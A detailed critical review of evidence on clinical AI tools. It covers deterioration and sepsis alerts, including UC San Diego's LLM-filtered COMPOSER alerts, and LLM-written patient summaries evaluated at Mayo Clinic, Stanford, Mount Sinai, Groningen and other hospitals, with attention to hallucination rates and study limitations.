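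Gallo and colleagues did not measure alarm burden or how long the meetings took. In their study, 771 patients reached a score of 65, or roughly one per unit every two or three days of participation. The load was therefore light, though each alert interrupted two people and patients may have triggered more than one alert.

### Would a remote reviewer still help?

Alerts sent directly to staff have also failed to reduce transfers to intensive care. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), the software identified high-risk patients well: 10.4% of those who had an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the rest. But notifying a nurse did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care. Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) sent alerts directly to the rapid response team in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, which included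 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital. Transfers to intensive care were almost the same with the alerts (17.8%) as without them (18.2%).

A later study at Mount Sinai in New York had a better result. Its software created alerts for every group of patients but sent them to clinicians for only some groups. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that the patients whose alerts were sent were less likely to die within 30 days and more likely to receive drugs that support the heart and circulation.

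These studies compare alerts with no alerts, and none sent some of the alerts to a remote reviewer first. They show that direct alerts can accompany better outcomes, but not whether having a nurse check the same alerts first would have done more good or caused less work. Comparing the programmes' death rates with Kaiser's does not help much, because the patients differ too widely. Before its programme, 23.1% of RWJBarnabas's high-risk patients died in hospital, as did 14.4% of Kaiser's comparison patients and 0.95% of patients in CONCERN's comparison units, where the trial counted nearly everyone, not only those at high risk.

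Prior review also takes time. Kaiser's 12-hour forecast allows for it, but if Epic's index gives only an hour's warning, a chart review and a telephone call could use up much of that hour. RWJBarnabas's wish to avoid delays is a reasonable argument against adding a review, although the threshold it chose may give more warning.

Stanford's alerts flagged only one patient per unit every two or three days, so a reviewer could have prevented few interruptions. At that alert threshold, sensitivity was about 20%. A lower threshold would produce more false alerts for a reviewer to remove.

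Clinicians in all of these programmes still judged the alerts, but later than at Kaiser. At RWJBarnabas, a team trained in critical care did this and could examine the patient in person. A remote nurse has less information but does not have to leave a bedside to read the chart. In a small hospital where the rapid response nurse also looks after ward patients, every false alert takes that nurse away from them, so remote review could be more useful there than in a hospital with a dedicated team.

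## Sepsis alerts at UC San Diego: a language model that reads the notes first

The two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health use an LLM to help decide which sepsis alerts reach nurses, whereas RWJBarnabas uses fixed rules to decide which alerts reach its rapid response team. When the main sepsis model is uncertain, the LLM searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or another illness, and the system can withhold the alert.

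### The older model, COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within about four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications, but not the notes. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe training and testing it on data from 515,720 patients. COMPOSER also checks whether a patient's data resemble the cases it was trained on. If not, perhaps because many measurements are missing, it labels the case indeterminate and gives no prediction. This happened about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% of the time for patients with it.

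Since December 2022, COMPOSER's alerts have gone to the patient's nurse. According to Brooks, Gabriel Wardi, one of the developers, said this was because emergency nurses at UC San Diego have at most four patients each, while a physician may have more than a dozen. Nurses can answer that they will notify the physician immediately, that sepsis treatment is already in progress, or that they suspect no infection. A nurse therefore reviews each alert before it interrupts the physician.

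Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, counted 235 alerts a month in the first five months, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify the physician in about 55% of cases and closed 5.9% of alerts without answering. With so few alerts, COMPOSER added little to a nurse's workload even before the LLM was introduced. Removing false alerts could still make nurses take the remaining ones more seriously.

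### How the LLM decides

The older model sent an alert at a score of 0.6. The new system, COMPOSER-LLM, starts considering patients at 0.5. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describe these steps:

1. If the score is 0.75 or more, the alert goes out whatever the notes contain.
2. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the software splits the patient's notes into passages and selects the five most relevant to each of about 50 signs and symptoms.
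3. The LLM answers whether each sign is present and gives a short reason. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. Likelihood calculators use the answers to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as pancreatitis, heart failure and cardiogenic shock.
5. The alert goes out only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the LLM has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

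After an alert, the system stays silent about that patient for six hours.

The calculators use Bayes' rule. For a disease D and the signs S₁ to Sₘ that the LLM found, the formula is:

P(D | S₁…Sₘ) = P(D) × P(S₁ | D) × … × P(Sₘ | D) ÷ P(S₁…Sₘ)

The calculation starts with how common the disease is, multiplies by how often each sign occurs in patients who have it, and divides by how common that set of signs is overall. Multiplying assumes that the signs occur independently in those patients. Fever and raised inflammatory markers often occur together, so the formula can count much the same evidence twice.

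The developers tuned the probabilities to patient data from September 2023, and some of them look odd if read as medical facts. Shashikumar and Nemati list the probabilities for a simpler version, which calculates only the likelihood of sepsis, in *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*. Fever has a value of 0.9 and low blood pressure only 0.05, although severe sepsis often lowers blood pressure.

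The LLM is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that UC San Diego runs in its own secure cloud. When the researchers simply asked it whether the patient had sepsis, the results were much worse than COMPOSER-LLM's on the same patients, with a sensitivity of 34.4% instead of 72.1% and a PPV of 35.1%. Scores of 0.75 or more still triggered an alert automatically in that test, so high scores alone can have detected no more than 34.4% of the septic patients. More than half of COMPOSER-LLM's correct detections therefore depended on the LLM's answers.

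Those answers can be wrong. In an example that Shashikumar and Nemati published, Mixtral reported that a patient had normal blood pressure and a normal pulse, but when asked about organ dysfunction in the same patient, it answered yes and cited low blood pressure and a fast pulse. Two of the developers checked the LLM's output for 50 patients and saw no "significant hallucinations", according to *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM*, which gives no error rate.

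If the LLM wrongly finds an infection, the nurse can dismiss the alert, but she cannot recover an alert the system has withheld, as with the heart-recorder filters.

### Fewer false alerts in a silent test

From 1 May to 15 June 2024, COMPOSER-LLM ran on live data in both emergency departments, but the nurses did not see its alerts. The test included 754 patient visits, of which 139 involved sepsis. The researchers had already tested the system on 1,320 visits from October to December 2023. The last column of the table below converts the false alert rates to a 20-bed unit.

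| Data and system | Sensitivity | PPV | False alerts per patient-hour | False alerts per day, 20 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 | 17.8 |
| 2023, LLM with sepsis calculator only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 | 10.1 |
| 2023, COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 | 4.2 |
| 2024, COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 | 16.3 |
| 2024, LLM with sepsis calculator only | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 | 9.6 |
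| 2024, COMPOSER-LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 | 4.1 |

Based on the 2024 test, false alerts in a 20-bed unit would fall from one every hour and a half to one every six hours. But the researchers included only patients whose score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so these rates apply to a unit filled with such patients. A real emergency department also has many patients whose scores never come near the threshold. In Boussina and colleagues' study, the two departments together had fewer than eight alerts a day, counting both true and false alerts.

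Total alerts fall by a smaller percentage than false alerts because the true alerts remain. The sensitivity and PPV imply that the older model would have raised alerts for about 390 of the 754 visits and COMPOSER-LLM for about 170, a reduction of 57%, compared with 75% for false alerts.

The researchers' method of counting false alerts probably makes the new system look better than it is. Under the rule for live use, an alert goes out if sepsis ranks anywhere in the top five. For patients with sepsis, the researchers counted any such ranking as a correct alert, but for patients without sepsis, they counted a false alert only if sepsis ranked first. If a patient has pancreatitis, the LLM suspects an infection, and sepsis ranks third, the nurse would receive an alert, but the researchers would not count it as false.

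The true PPV is therefore probably below 58.2%, but Shashikumar and colleagues do not report the figures needed to calculate it. The version with only a sepsis calculator does not rank conditions, so this counting rule could not have inflated its results. That version reduced false alerts by 41% in the 2024 test, which is a more cautious estimate of what an LLM can achieve by searching the notes.

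### Equal sensitivity, different patients

Both systems detected 70.8% of the septic patients in the 2024 test. The test included only 139 such patients, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 78%. The two systems may not have detected the same patients.

The supplement's results for several versions of COMPOSER-LLM can be used to estimate how much the patients differed in the 2023 data. In each version, the LLM checks a different range of scores, and every score above that range triggers an alert.

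| Scores the LLM checks | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 78.4% | 30.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 (the version tested in 2024) | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% |

The version in the top row sends an alert for every score of 0.6 or more, as the older model did, and the LLM can only add alerts for scores between 0.5 and 0.6. This version's sensitivity is 82.5%, compared with 72.9% for the older model, so the LLM's extra alerts identified another 9.6% of the septic patients.

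When the LLM also checks scores from 0.6 to 0.75, sensitivity falls by 10.4 percentage points. All the patients missed because of this step had scores high enough to trigger an alert from the older model. The 2023 data included about 215 septic patients, so COMPOSER-LLM missed about 22 whom the older model had detected, or one in seven of the older model's correct detections, and detected about 21 whom the older model had missed. The six-hour silence after each alert could change these numbers slightly.

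This exchange could be harmful even though the totals are almost equal. An alert is most useful when nobody has thought of sepsis. If a physician has not considered an infection, the notes are less likely to mention one, and the system is more likely to withhold the alert. The LLM can infer an infection from symptoms, but only if somebody recorded them. The patients it adds have notes that suggest an infection, so their physicians may already have suspected it. COMPOSER-LLM may have withheld alerts for some patients who needed them and added alerts for others who did not. Shashikumar and colleagues do not compare the two groups, so it is unknown whether this happened.

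If alerts shifted between patients in the same way in the 2024 test, about 14 patients lost their alert and 13 gained one. With such small numbers, true sensitivity could have fallen by several percentage points without the test showing it.

The table also shows that UC San Diego could have used the LLM to find more patients. The version in the top row detects about 21 more of the 215 septic patients than the older model does, and its PPV is slightly higher. The developers instead chose a version that keeps sensitivity roughly the same and removes most of the false alerts.

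The test did not count septic patients as missed if their score never exceeded 0.5, so sensitivity among all septic patients in the emergency departments must be below 70.8%. At the rate in Boussina and colleagues' study, the departments would have had about 365 septic patients in 46 days, but the test included 139. Some of the gap exists because the researchers also left out patients who already had sepsis when the predictions began and made no predictions for patients who had received antibiotics.

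The definition of sepsis also leaves out infections that both the staff and the software overlooked. A patient counted as septic only if clinicians had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics.

For half of the septic patients in the 2024 test, the system could have given at most about 20 minutes' warning, because they developed sepsis within 2.3 hours of triage (the first assessment on arrival) and predictions began two hours after triage. In the 2023 test, the LLM also could not run until certain notes were available. In 2024 it could use unfinished notes, which shortens the delay but gives it less text to search.

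### The review of 50 false alerts

Two physicians who co-wrote the study read the charts of 50 patients for whom COMPOSER-LLM had raised a false alert. They judged whether there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection at the time of the alert. Both found reason in the same 31 patients (62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48 to 74%), and one physician found it in one more patient.

In a blog post, *COMPOSER-LLM*, the developers argue that this finding raises the system's "effective" PPV above 80%. If 58.2% of alerts are true and 62% of the rest concern a suspected infection, the total is 84%, but an alert for a suspected infection is not a correct prediction of sepsis. In their paper, Shashikumar and colleagues write that 62% of the patients with false alerts *had* bacterial infections, although the reviewers had judged only whether an infection was suspected.

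A high share was to be expected, because the LLM has to find a suspicion of bacterial infection before an alert goes through, unless the patient's score is at least 0.75. Some of the 19 patients without a suspected infection may have had scores that high. For the others, the LLM found a suspicion of infection that the two physicians did not.

Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that some of the 31 patients may have benefited from an early examination. Others may have received antibiotics they did not need. The study measured neither outcome. The physicians did not review false alerts from the older model, so it is unknown whether the LLM increased the share that were useful.

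The review covered only alerts that were sent, so it could not reveal mistakes among the withheld ones. Unlike the Scottish heart clinics, which had no independent record of which patients had an arrhythmia, UC San Diego's researchers knew which patients had developed sepsis. They could have read the charts of those whose alerts the LLM withheld to see whether the notes lacked the necessary information or the LLM had missed it.

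### Deaths under the older model

Only Boussina and colleagues' study links COMPOSER to fewer deaths, and it took place before UC San Diego added the LLM. The researchers compared 5,065 septic patients from before the alerts began with 1,152 from the first five months afterwards. They used a statistical model and data from the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the alerts, accounting for the season and patients' other illnesses.

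With COMPOSER in use, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with an estimated 11.4% without it (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points is a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths in five months. But the death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen.

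Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison hospital without the alerts. The departments also recorded more septic patients per day, 7.9 compared with 7.2. If the alerts led physicians to test and treat milder infections, the extra mild cases could explain part of the fall in deaths, as they might at RWJBarnabas. But patients' illness scores at the onset of sepsis were about the same in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation.

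Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse answered that she would notify the physician. The alerts could plausibly save lives this way, but nurses probably chose that answer for the patients who looked most ill, and physicians would have treated those patients quickly anyway. Boussina and colleagues did not compare alerts to nurses with alerts sent straight to physicians, so the nurse's contribution is unknown. They also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

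### COMPOSER-LLM in live use

UC San Diego switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM in August 2024. The only study of the new version's live use appears to be a conference abstract from May 2026, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*. It compares 20 months of COMPOSER use with eight months of COMPOSER-LLM use. The share of alerts that staff answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, a statistically significant change.

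That result suggests that the alerts became more relevant, but they also became more frequent. The abstract reports 2,539 alert events in the first period and 1,978 in the second, which works out to about 127 a month before the change and 247 a month afterwards. The number answered with "no infection suspected" would then have risen too, from between 32 and 38 a month to between 44 and 54.

The silent test's results, by contrast, imply that fewer patients would trigger an alert with the new model, about 110 a month compared with 260 for the older one. Uncounted false alerts in that test and repeated alerts for the same patient could each explain part of the discrepancy. The abstract may also count alerts differently, since Boussina and colleagues reported 235 a month for the first five months of the same earlier period. Without a definition of "alert event", we can't tell from these numbers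 how the burden changed. No published figure from live use shows that nurses received fewer alerts.

The abstract's evidence on safety is the time to antibiotics. The median fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the change was not significant. The authors conclude that the LLM did not delay treatment, but the abstract reports no test of non-inferiority. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 280 minutes with the LLM version, compared with at least 249 before. The abstract does not specify whether these times cover all septic patients or only those with an alert. If only those with an alert, the times leave out everyone whose alert the LLM withheld. The abstract does not report deaths.

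Shashikumar and Nemati called for randomised trials of COMPOSER-LLM, but none appears to have been published. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison, Quintero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a different LLM tool in the same emergency departments. The researchers randomly assigned 66 physicians to receive feedback on their sepsis care or to work as usual. After a patient left, the LLM checked whether the care had met a US quality standard. Physicians met the standard for 82.9% of patients with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly.

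The feedback trial began in December 2024, when COMPOSER-LLM was already running in both departments. Physicians in both groups received its alerts, so the trial cannot show how the alerts affected patients. The feedback may also have affected how quickly some physicians gave antibiotics during the last months of the study reported in the conference abstract.

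## AI summaries of hospital records read and edited by clinicians

At UC San Diego, an LLM searches the patient's notes to help decide whether to send a sepsis alert. At other hospitals, LLMs write summaries that clinicians read after an alert, at a handover or when a patient goes home. These summaries cannot reduce the number of alerts, but they can save time if checking one is quicker than reading the record.

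### Mayo Clinic: a summary triggered by an alert

Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has built a summary tool for its electronic ICU, a service whose staff remotely monitor patients at risk of deteriorating. Herasevich, Strechen and Barwise describe it in a 2026 abstract in *Critical Care Medicine*. Gemini 2.5, an LLM from Google, summarizes the patient's record in response to a deterioration alert and a one-line question. It can process more than 45 documents in less than a minute.

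A panel of clinicians judged the summaries complete enough in 99% of cases. It found that they correctly identified every major diagnosis, put the major events in the right order and contained no critical hallucinations. These are very good results, but the abstract does not give the number of summaries. A share that rounds to 99% requires at least 67 cases, and with only 67 cases, a true critical hallucination rate of about 4% could still produce none.

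The abstract also leaves out how "critical" was defined, how many less serious hallucinations there were, and whether the panel compared each summary with all of its source documents.

Herasevich and colleagues organised the evaluation by the Kirkpatrick model, which judges training courses by participants' reactions, learning, behaviour and results. Clinicians reacted well to the tool. Under behaviour, the abstract reports feedback that the tool could speed up decisions, not a measurement of whether it did. The abstract gives no patient outcomes and no count of alarms or alerts. The time of under a minute is the software's running time and excludes the time a clinician needs to read and check the summary and decide what to do.

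Mayo Clinic has registered a study of such a tool at its hospitals in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona. The listing gives the study's purpose as evaluating clinical utility, accuracy and usability. "Utility" could include faster responses, but neither alarms nor patient outcomes are among the stated aims. The listing shows no publications. It existed by August 2025, before the abstract appeared, so it may describe the same work rather than a later, larger test.

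A panel's ratings also depend on who sits on it. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026), three ICU physicians tested another intensive care tool, ICUGuardian, by replaying patients' records and pausing to ask their own questions. For each question, they saw one answer from ICUGuardian and one from a simpler system using the same LLM, without knowing which was which. They rated 93.7% of ICUGuardian's answers as usable and raised safety concerns in 2.4%, compared with 84.1% and 8.2% for the simpler system. But the share of ICUGuardian's answers rated usable without changes ranged from 18.9% to 78.9% across the three physicians.

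### Stanford: overnight drafts for 11 physicians

Stanford tested AI-drafted summaries that physicians could edit before adding them to the record. The pilot ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in Redwood City, California. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the unit's 11 hospitalists (physicians who specialise in hospital patients) received an email every morning with a draft for each of their patients. The draft covered the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay for the patient's next doctor. The hospitalists could use it, edit it or ignore it.

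The tool, MedAgentBrief, ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), it wrote a draft from the physicians' notes, refined it and then checked it for hallucinations. Each statement linked to the note it came from.

During the pilot, 384 patients left the unit. The tool wrote new drafts every night, 1,274 in total. Physicians edited and used text from the drafts in 219 discharge summaries (57%).

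The physicians also gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. Many of the omissions were due to timing, since a draft written at midnight cannot include what happens the next morning. Others were laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, or details the model had not prioritized. A physician who knows the patient can fill many of these gaps quickly.

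The 100 drafts were not a random sample. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they did not use. If they sometimes left a draft unused because it was poor, the true error rates are higher than the feedback suggests. They may also have ignored drafts for unrelated reasons, such as having already written the summary.

### Potential harm and harm to patients

The main safety result is that physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 drafts. They rated 11 as potentially causing mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's article gives 21 for mild harm, but the total would then be 110.)

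These ratings concern what could happen if a draft went out unedited. The physicians edited the drafts they used, so the ratings do not show whether the tool was safe when combined with physician review. To assess that, researchers would need two things the pilot did not provide: a count of the errors left in the finished summaries, and a follow-up of patients after discharge that compared wrong prescriptions, missed tests and readmissions with those of patients whose physicians wrote without help.

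Physicians can also rate only the errors they notice. April Liang, a Stanford physician who co-wrote the study, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients whom she had met shortly before they went home. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which mattered for later care and which she had not been fully aware of. If the draft had left out the anaemia, a physician new to the patient might not have noticed the omission and might have rated the draft as harmless.

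Ratings can err in the other direction too. In the draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm, the tool wrote that the patient switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The next doctor might have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers nevertheless decided that the draft posed no risk.

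### Ten minutes felt, three minutes logged

The Stanford physicians believed that the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but logs from the record system showed much smaller savings. Among the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, median time per summary fell for five, by up to 2.9 minutes, and rose for two, by up to 1.5 minutes. The overall change was not statistically significant.

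The researchers think that correcting a draft feels like less effort than writing from scratch. The logs may also have missed part of the work. They recorded time spent on the discharge summary itself, a median of 10.7 minutes before the pilot, while Liang estimates that the whole task takes her 15 to 30 minutes. The logs might not show time saved when a draft spared a physician a search through old notes, or time spent reading the emailed draft, so the real saving could be larger or smaller than three minutes.

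Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, below the usual cutoff of 1.33 for significant burnout. The change was statistically significant, but only ten physicians answered both surveys, all knew they were trying a new tool, and there was no comparison unit. Scores on a separate mental workload questionnaire fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could easily be chance. According to epocrates, the researchers also warn that the relief could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients.

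Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for another six months, then switched it off in April 2026 ahead of a similar tool from the supplier of its record system. The pilot's error rates are therefore for software the hospital no longer uses. François Grolleau, who led the study, is planning a system for evaluating suppliers' tools.

### Mount Sinai: unsupported statements in a supplier's tool

Mount Sinai in New York has evaluated a supplier's summariser built into Epic's record system. Bodanki and colleagues published the results as a preprint in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises them. The study covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a system of seven hospitals.

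The researchers built an AI detector that splits each summary into single factual statements and marks the ones the record does not support. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector marked 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinations.

The percentage is therefore a share of statements, not summaries. The average summary contained about 60 statements, and the detector marked about seven of them. Spending five seconds checking each statement would take a clinician five minutes per summary, which is a long time for someone responding to an alert.

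The detector may have wrongly marked some of the statements that Yesil Science describes as fabricated. Its labels matched physicians' labels on 96.95% of the 295 statements in the five test summaries and differed on nine. Even if the detector had wrongly marked all nine, and made such mistakes equally often elsewhere, the hallucination rate would still be almost 9%, though this estimate relies on only five summaries.

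High overall agreement with human reviewers can also hide many wrongly flagged statements, because most statements are plainly supported. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, describe a similar check at Duke University's hospitals. Scout answers questions about a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. An LLM judge agreed with human reviewers on 94% of the 187 claims in five of Scout's outputs, but the reviewers found that 11 of the 17 claims it marked as unsupported were supported.

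The Epic tool at Mount Sinai also used, on average, only 5.8% of the available notes. It may have omitted much less of the important information than this figure suggests, because hospital notes repeat each other and a well-chosen discharge letter may contain most of what matters from dozens of earlier entries. But if the summary does not mention a blood thinner, the reader cannot tell whether the patient takes none or the tool did not use the note that lists it.

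A tool may read so little partly because its model accepts a limited amount of text. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego, based on the first version of GPT-4 from March 2023. It could handle 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 6,000 English words, for the notes and the summary together. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a study of 99 emergency patients, the notes the researchers used from a single previous admission averaged about 5,600 words, which would almost have reached that limit. Newer models accept far more text, so this limit matters less now, but a tool may still read only certain types of note.

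When the Mount Sinai tool summarized the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two clinicians discussing a patient may therefore have read different accounts.

Of the clinicians who answered Mount Sinai's survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure is worrying for patients because it suggests too much trust in a tool that may get one statement in nine wrong, although Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of distrust.

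### Groningen: shorter summaries with more gaps

Physicians also make mistakes and leave things out, so an AI tool's error rate is more informative when compared with theirs. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at the University Medical Centre in Groningen, the Netherlands. They took the discharge letters that physicians had written for 292 patients in one week of April 2025 and had another Epic tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, write its own letter for each patient. Eight clinicians reviewed the letters, with two rating each pair without being told which version was which.

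| Measure | LLM version | Physician's version |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, median out of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total, median out of 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Trusted by one reviewer | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Trusted by neither | 3.1% | 0% |
| Average length, words | 124 | 204 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that the LLM's summaries were comparable in quality to the physicians', because the total scores did not differ. But the total weights conciseness and completeness equally, so brevity can offset a missing treatment plan. Completeness matters more for patient safety, and the reviewers' trust ratings fit that view. Reviewers did not fully trust 43 of the LLM's summaries, compared with 13 of the physicians'.

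Twenty of the LLM's summaries (6.8%) scored two or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the course of the illness, nine lacked the plan for further care, seven lacked some of the diagnostic tests and five lacked a diagnosis. A family doctor receiving such a letter would probably notice that a whole section is missing and could call the hospital, but a single missing drug in an otherwise full letter would be harder to spot.

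The reviewers found no hallucinations, but this count is unreliable because they did not have the patients' records and so could not tell a true statement from a plausible invention. They could notice only contradictions, medical impossibilities and differences between the two versions. Mehri and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that family doctors often read discharge letters without the record. That does make the trust ratings realistic.

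The selection of cases also limits the results. Of the 1,065 patients the hospital discharged that week, 300 had a finished physician's letter. The researchers excluded six cases because the tool failed to produce a summary. In ordinary use, the physician would have had to write one.

Mehri and colleagues switched off editing in this study to measure the LLM alone, without human review. In routine use at the hospital, physicians must review and edit the draft. A physician who knows the patient should catch many of the gaps in a draft, and the team is studying edited drafts separately.

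### Dallas: nurses who read what surgeons wrote

At Children's Health in Dallas, an AI tool rewrites surgeons' notes for the nurses who take over a child's intensive care after an operation. These nurses have not treated the child before they receive the summary. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports on an October 2026 conference session where two of the hospital's nurse leaders, Lindsey Patto and Brennan Lewis, presented a review of 117 summaries.

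Nurses rated the AI summaries above the surgeons' own in seven of nine respects, including thoroughness, usefulness and clarity. The AI replaced abbreviations with plain English, which helps nurses who don't know the surgeons' shorthand. But the summaries were not always accurate or up to date, and a nurse setting up drips and monitors depends most on those two qualities. Hagland gives no error counts, so it is unclear how often the summaries were wrong or outdated, or how serious the problems were.

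Patto said that some AI wording makes a nurse stop and wonder whether the surgeon meant it. The surgeon could tell at a glance, while the nurse has to find the original note or telephone. Patto also said that the AI version takes longer to read, although the nurses rated it as succinct. The presenters did not report reading times or patient outcomes.

Stanford's physicians mostly edited summaries of patients they had been treating, so they could compare the text with what they remembered. A clinician in a remote ICU who opens a summary from Mayo's tool because of an alert may never have seen the patient, and has little except the record to check it against.

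### Why the error rates differ

Published error rates for AI summaries run from zero to about 12%, partly because researchers count different things. The lowest rates per sentence do not come from hospitals' own records. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta et al., 2025) reports tests of LLMs that turn medical consultations into notes. All seven authors list the London company Tortus AI as an affiliation. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, as cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

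| Source | What the percentages count | Hallucinations | Omissions | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herasevich and colleagues (Mayo) | Cases | 0 critical | About 1% not complete enough | Panel of clinicians |
| Stanford pilot | Drafts with at least one error | 2%, plus 20% with inaccuracies | 25% | Physicians who received the drafts |
| Yesil Science (Mount Sinai) | Statements | 11.79% | No rate given | AI detector |
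| Mehri and colleagues (Groningen) | Summaries | None found | 6.8% with very low completeness | Clinicians without the record |
| Gao and colleagues (Duke) | Claims in five outputs | 3.2% unsupported | No rate given | People with the record |
| Pimenta's team | Sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% | Clinicians |

Even when each statement is unlikely to be a hallucination, a long summary can have a high chance of containing at least one. If each of 60 statements independently has a 1% chance of being a hallucination, the chance of at least one in the summary is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Stanford's physicians reported hallucinations in only 2% of drafts. If those drafts were as long as Mount Sinai's summaries, the rate per statement would be about 0.03%, several hundred times lower than the rate the detector found at Mount Sinai.

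Differences in the tools and in how errors were counted could explain part of this gap. MedAgentBrief checked its drafts for hallucinations before sending them. Stanford recorded inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, while Mount Sinai's detector may have counted some inaccuracies as hallucinations. Busy physicians reading their morning email were also much less likely to check every statement than a program built to do so, and no researcher used both physician review and automated detection on the same summaries.

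How much a physician edits a draft is an unreliable measure of its errors. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared LLM and physician summaries of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Physicians who were asked to bring each summary up to a quality standard changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physician-written text. The paper presents this as evidence that the LLM's summaries were better. Yet according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. Physicians may therefore have edited the LLM's text less partly because its smooth prose gave them less reason to look for mistakes.

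### Summaries with links to their sources

Links to the original notes should make checking faster. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries with such references on patients admitted with heart failure to Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The LLM first extracted facts from recent discharge letters, family doctors' notes and cardiology notes, following a template of what a physician needs to know about the disease. It then combined them into a summary that ended with a list of the source notes.

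Eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about every patient's heart failure. They had the record and an AI summary for half of the patients, and only the record for the other half.

Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Practice had a larger effect on time than the summary did, since the average fell from 12.50 minutes for the first patient to 8.57 for the last.

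The figures in the paper's abstract are more favourable, with 88.0% of answers correct when physicians used the summary and 86.4% when they did not. But physicians chose when to use the summary, so they may have used it for questions it answered clearly and gone to the record for the difficult ones.

The same problem affects the finding that physicians who relied more on the summary finished sooner. When a summary lacked an answer, the physician had to search the record, and so used the summary less and took longer. The comparison between physicians with and without access to a summary is more reliable, because the researchers decided who had access, and it shows at most a small benefit.

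Physicians with a summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so for only 27.6% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart medicine, compared with 82.7% of questions about earlier heart procedures.

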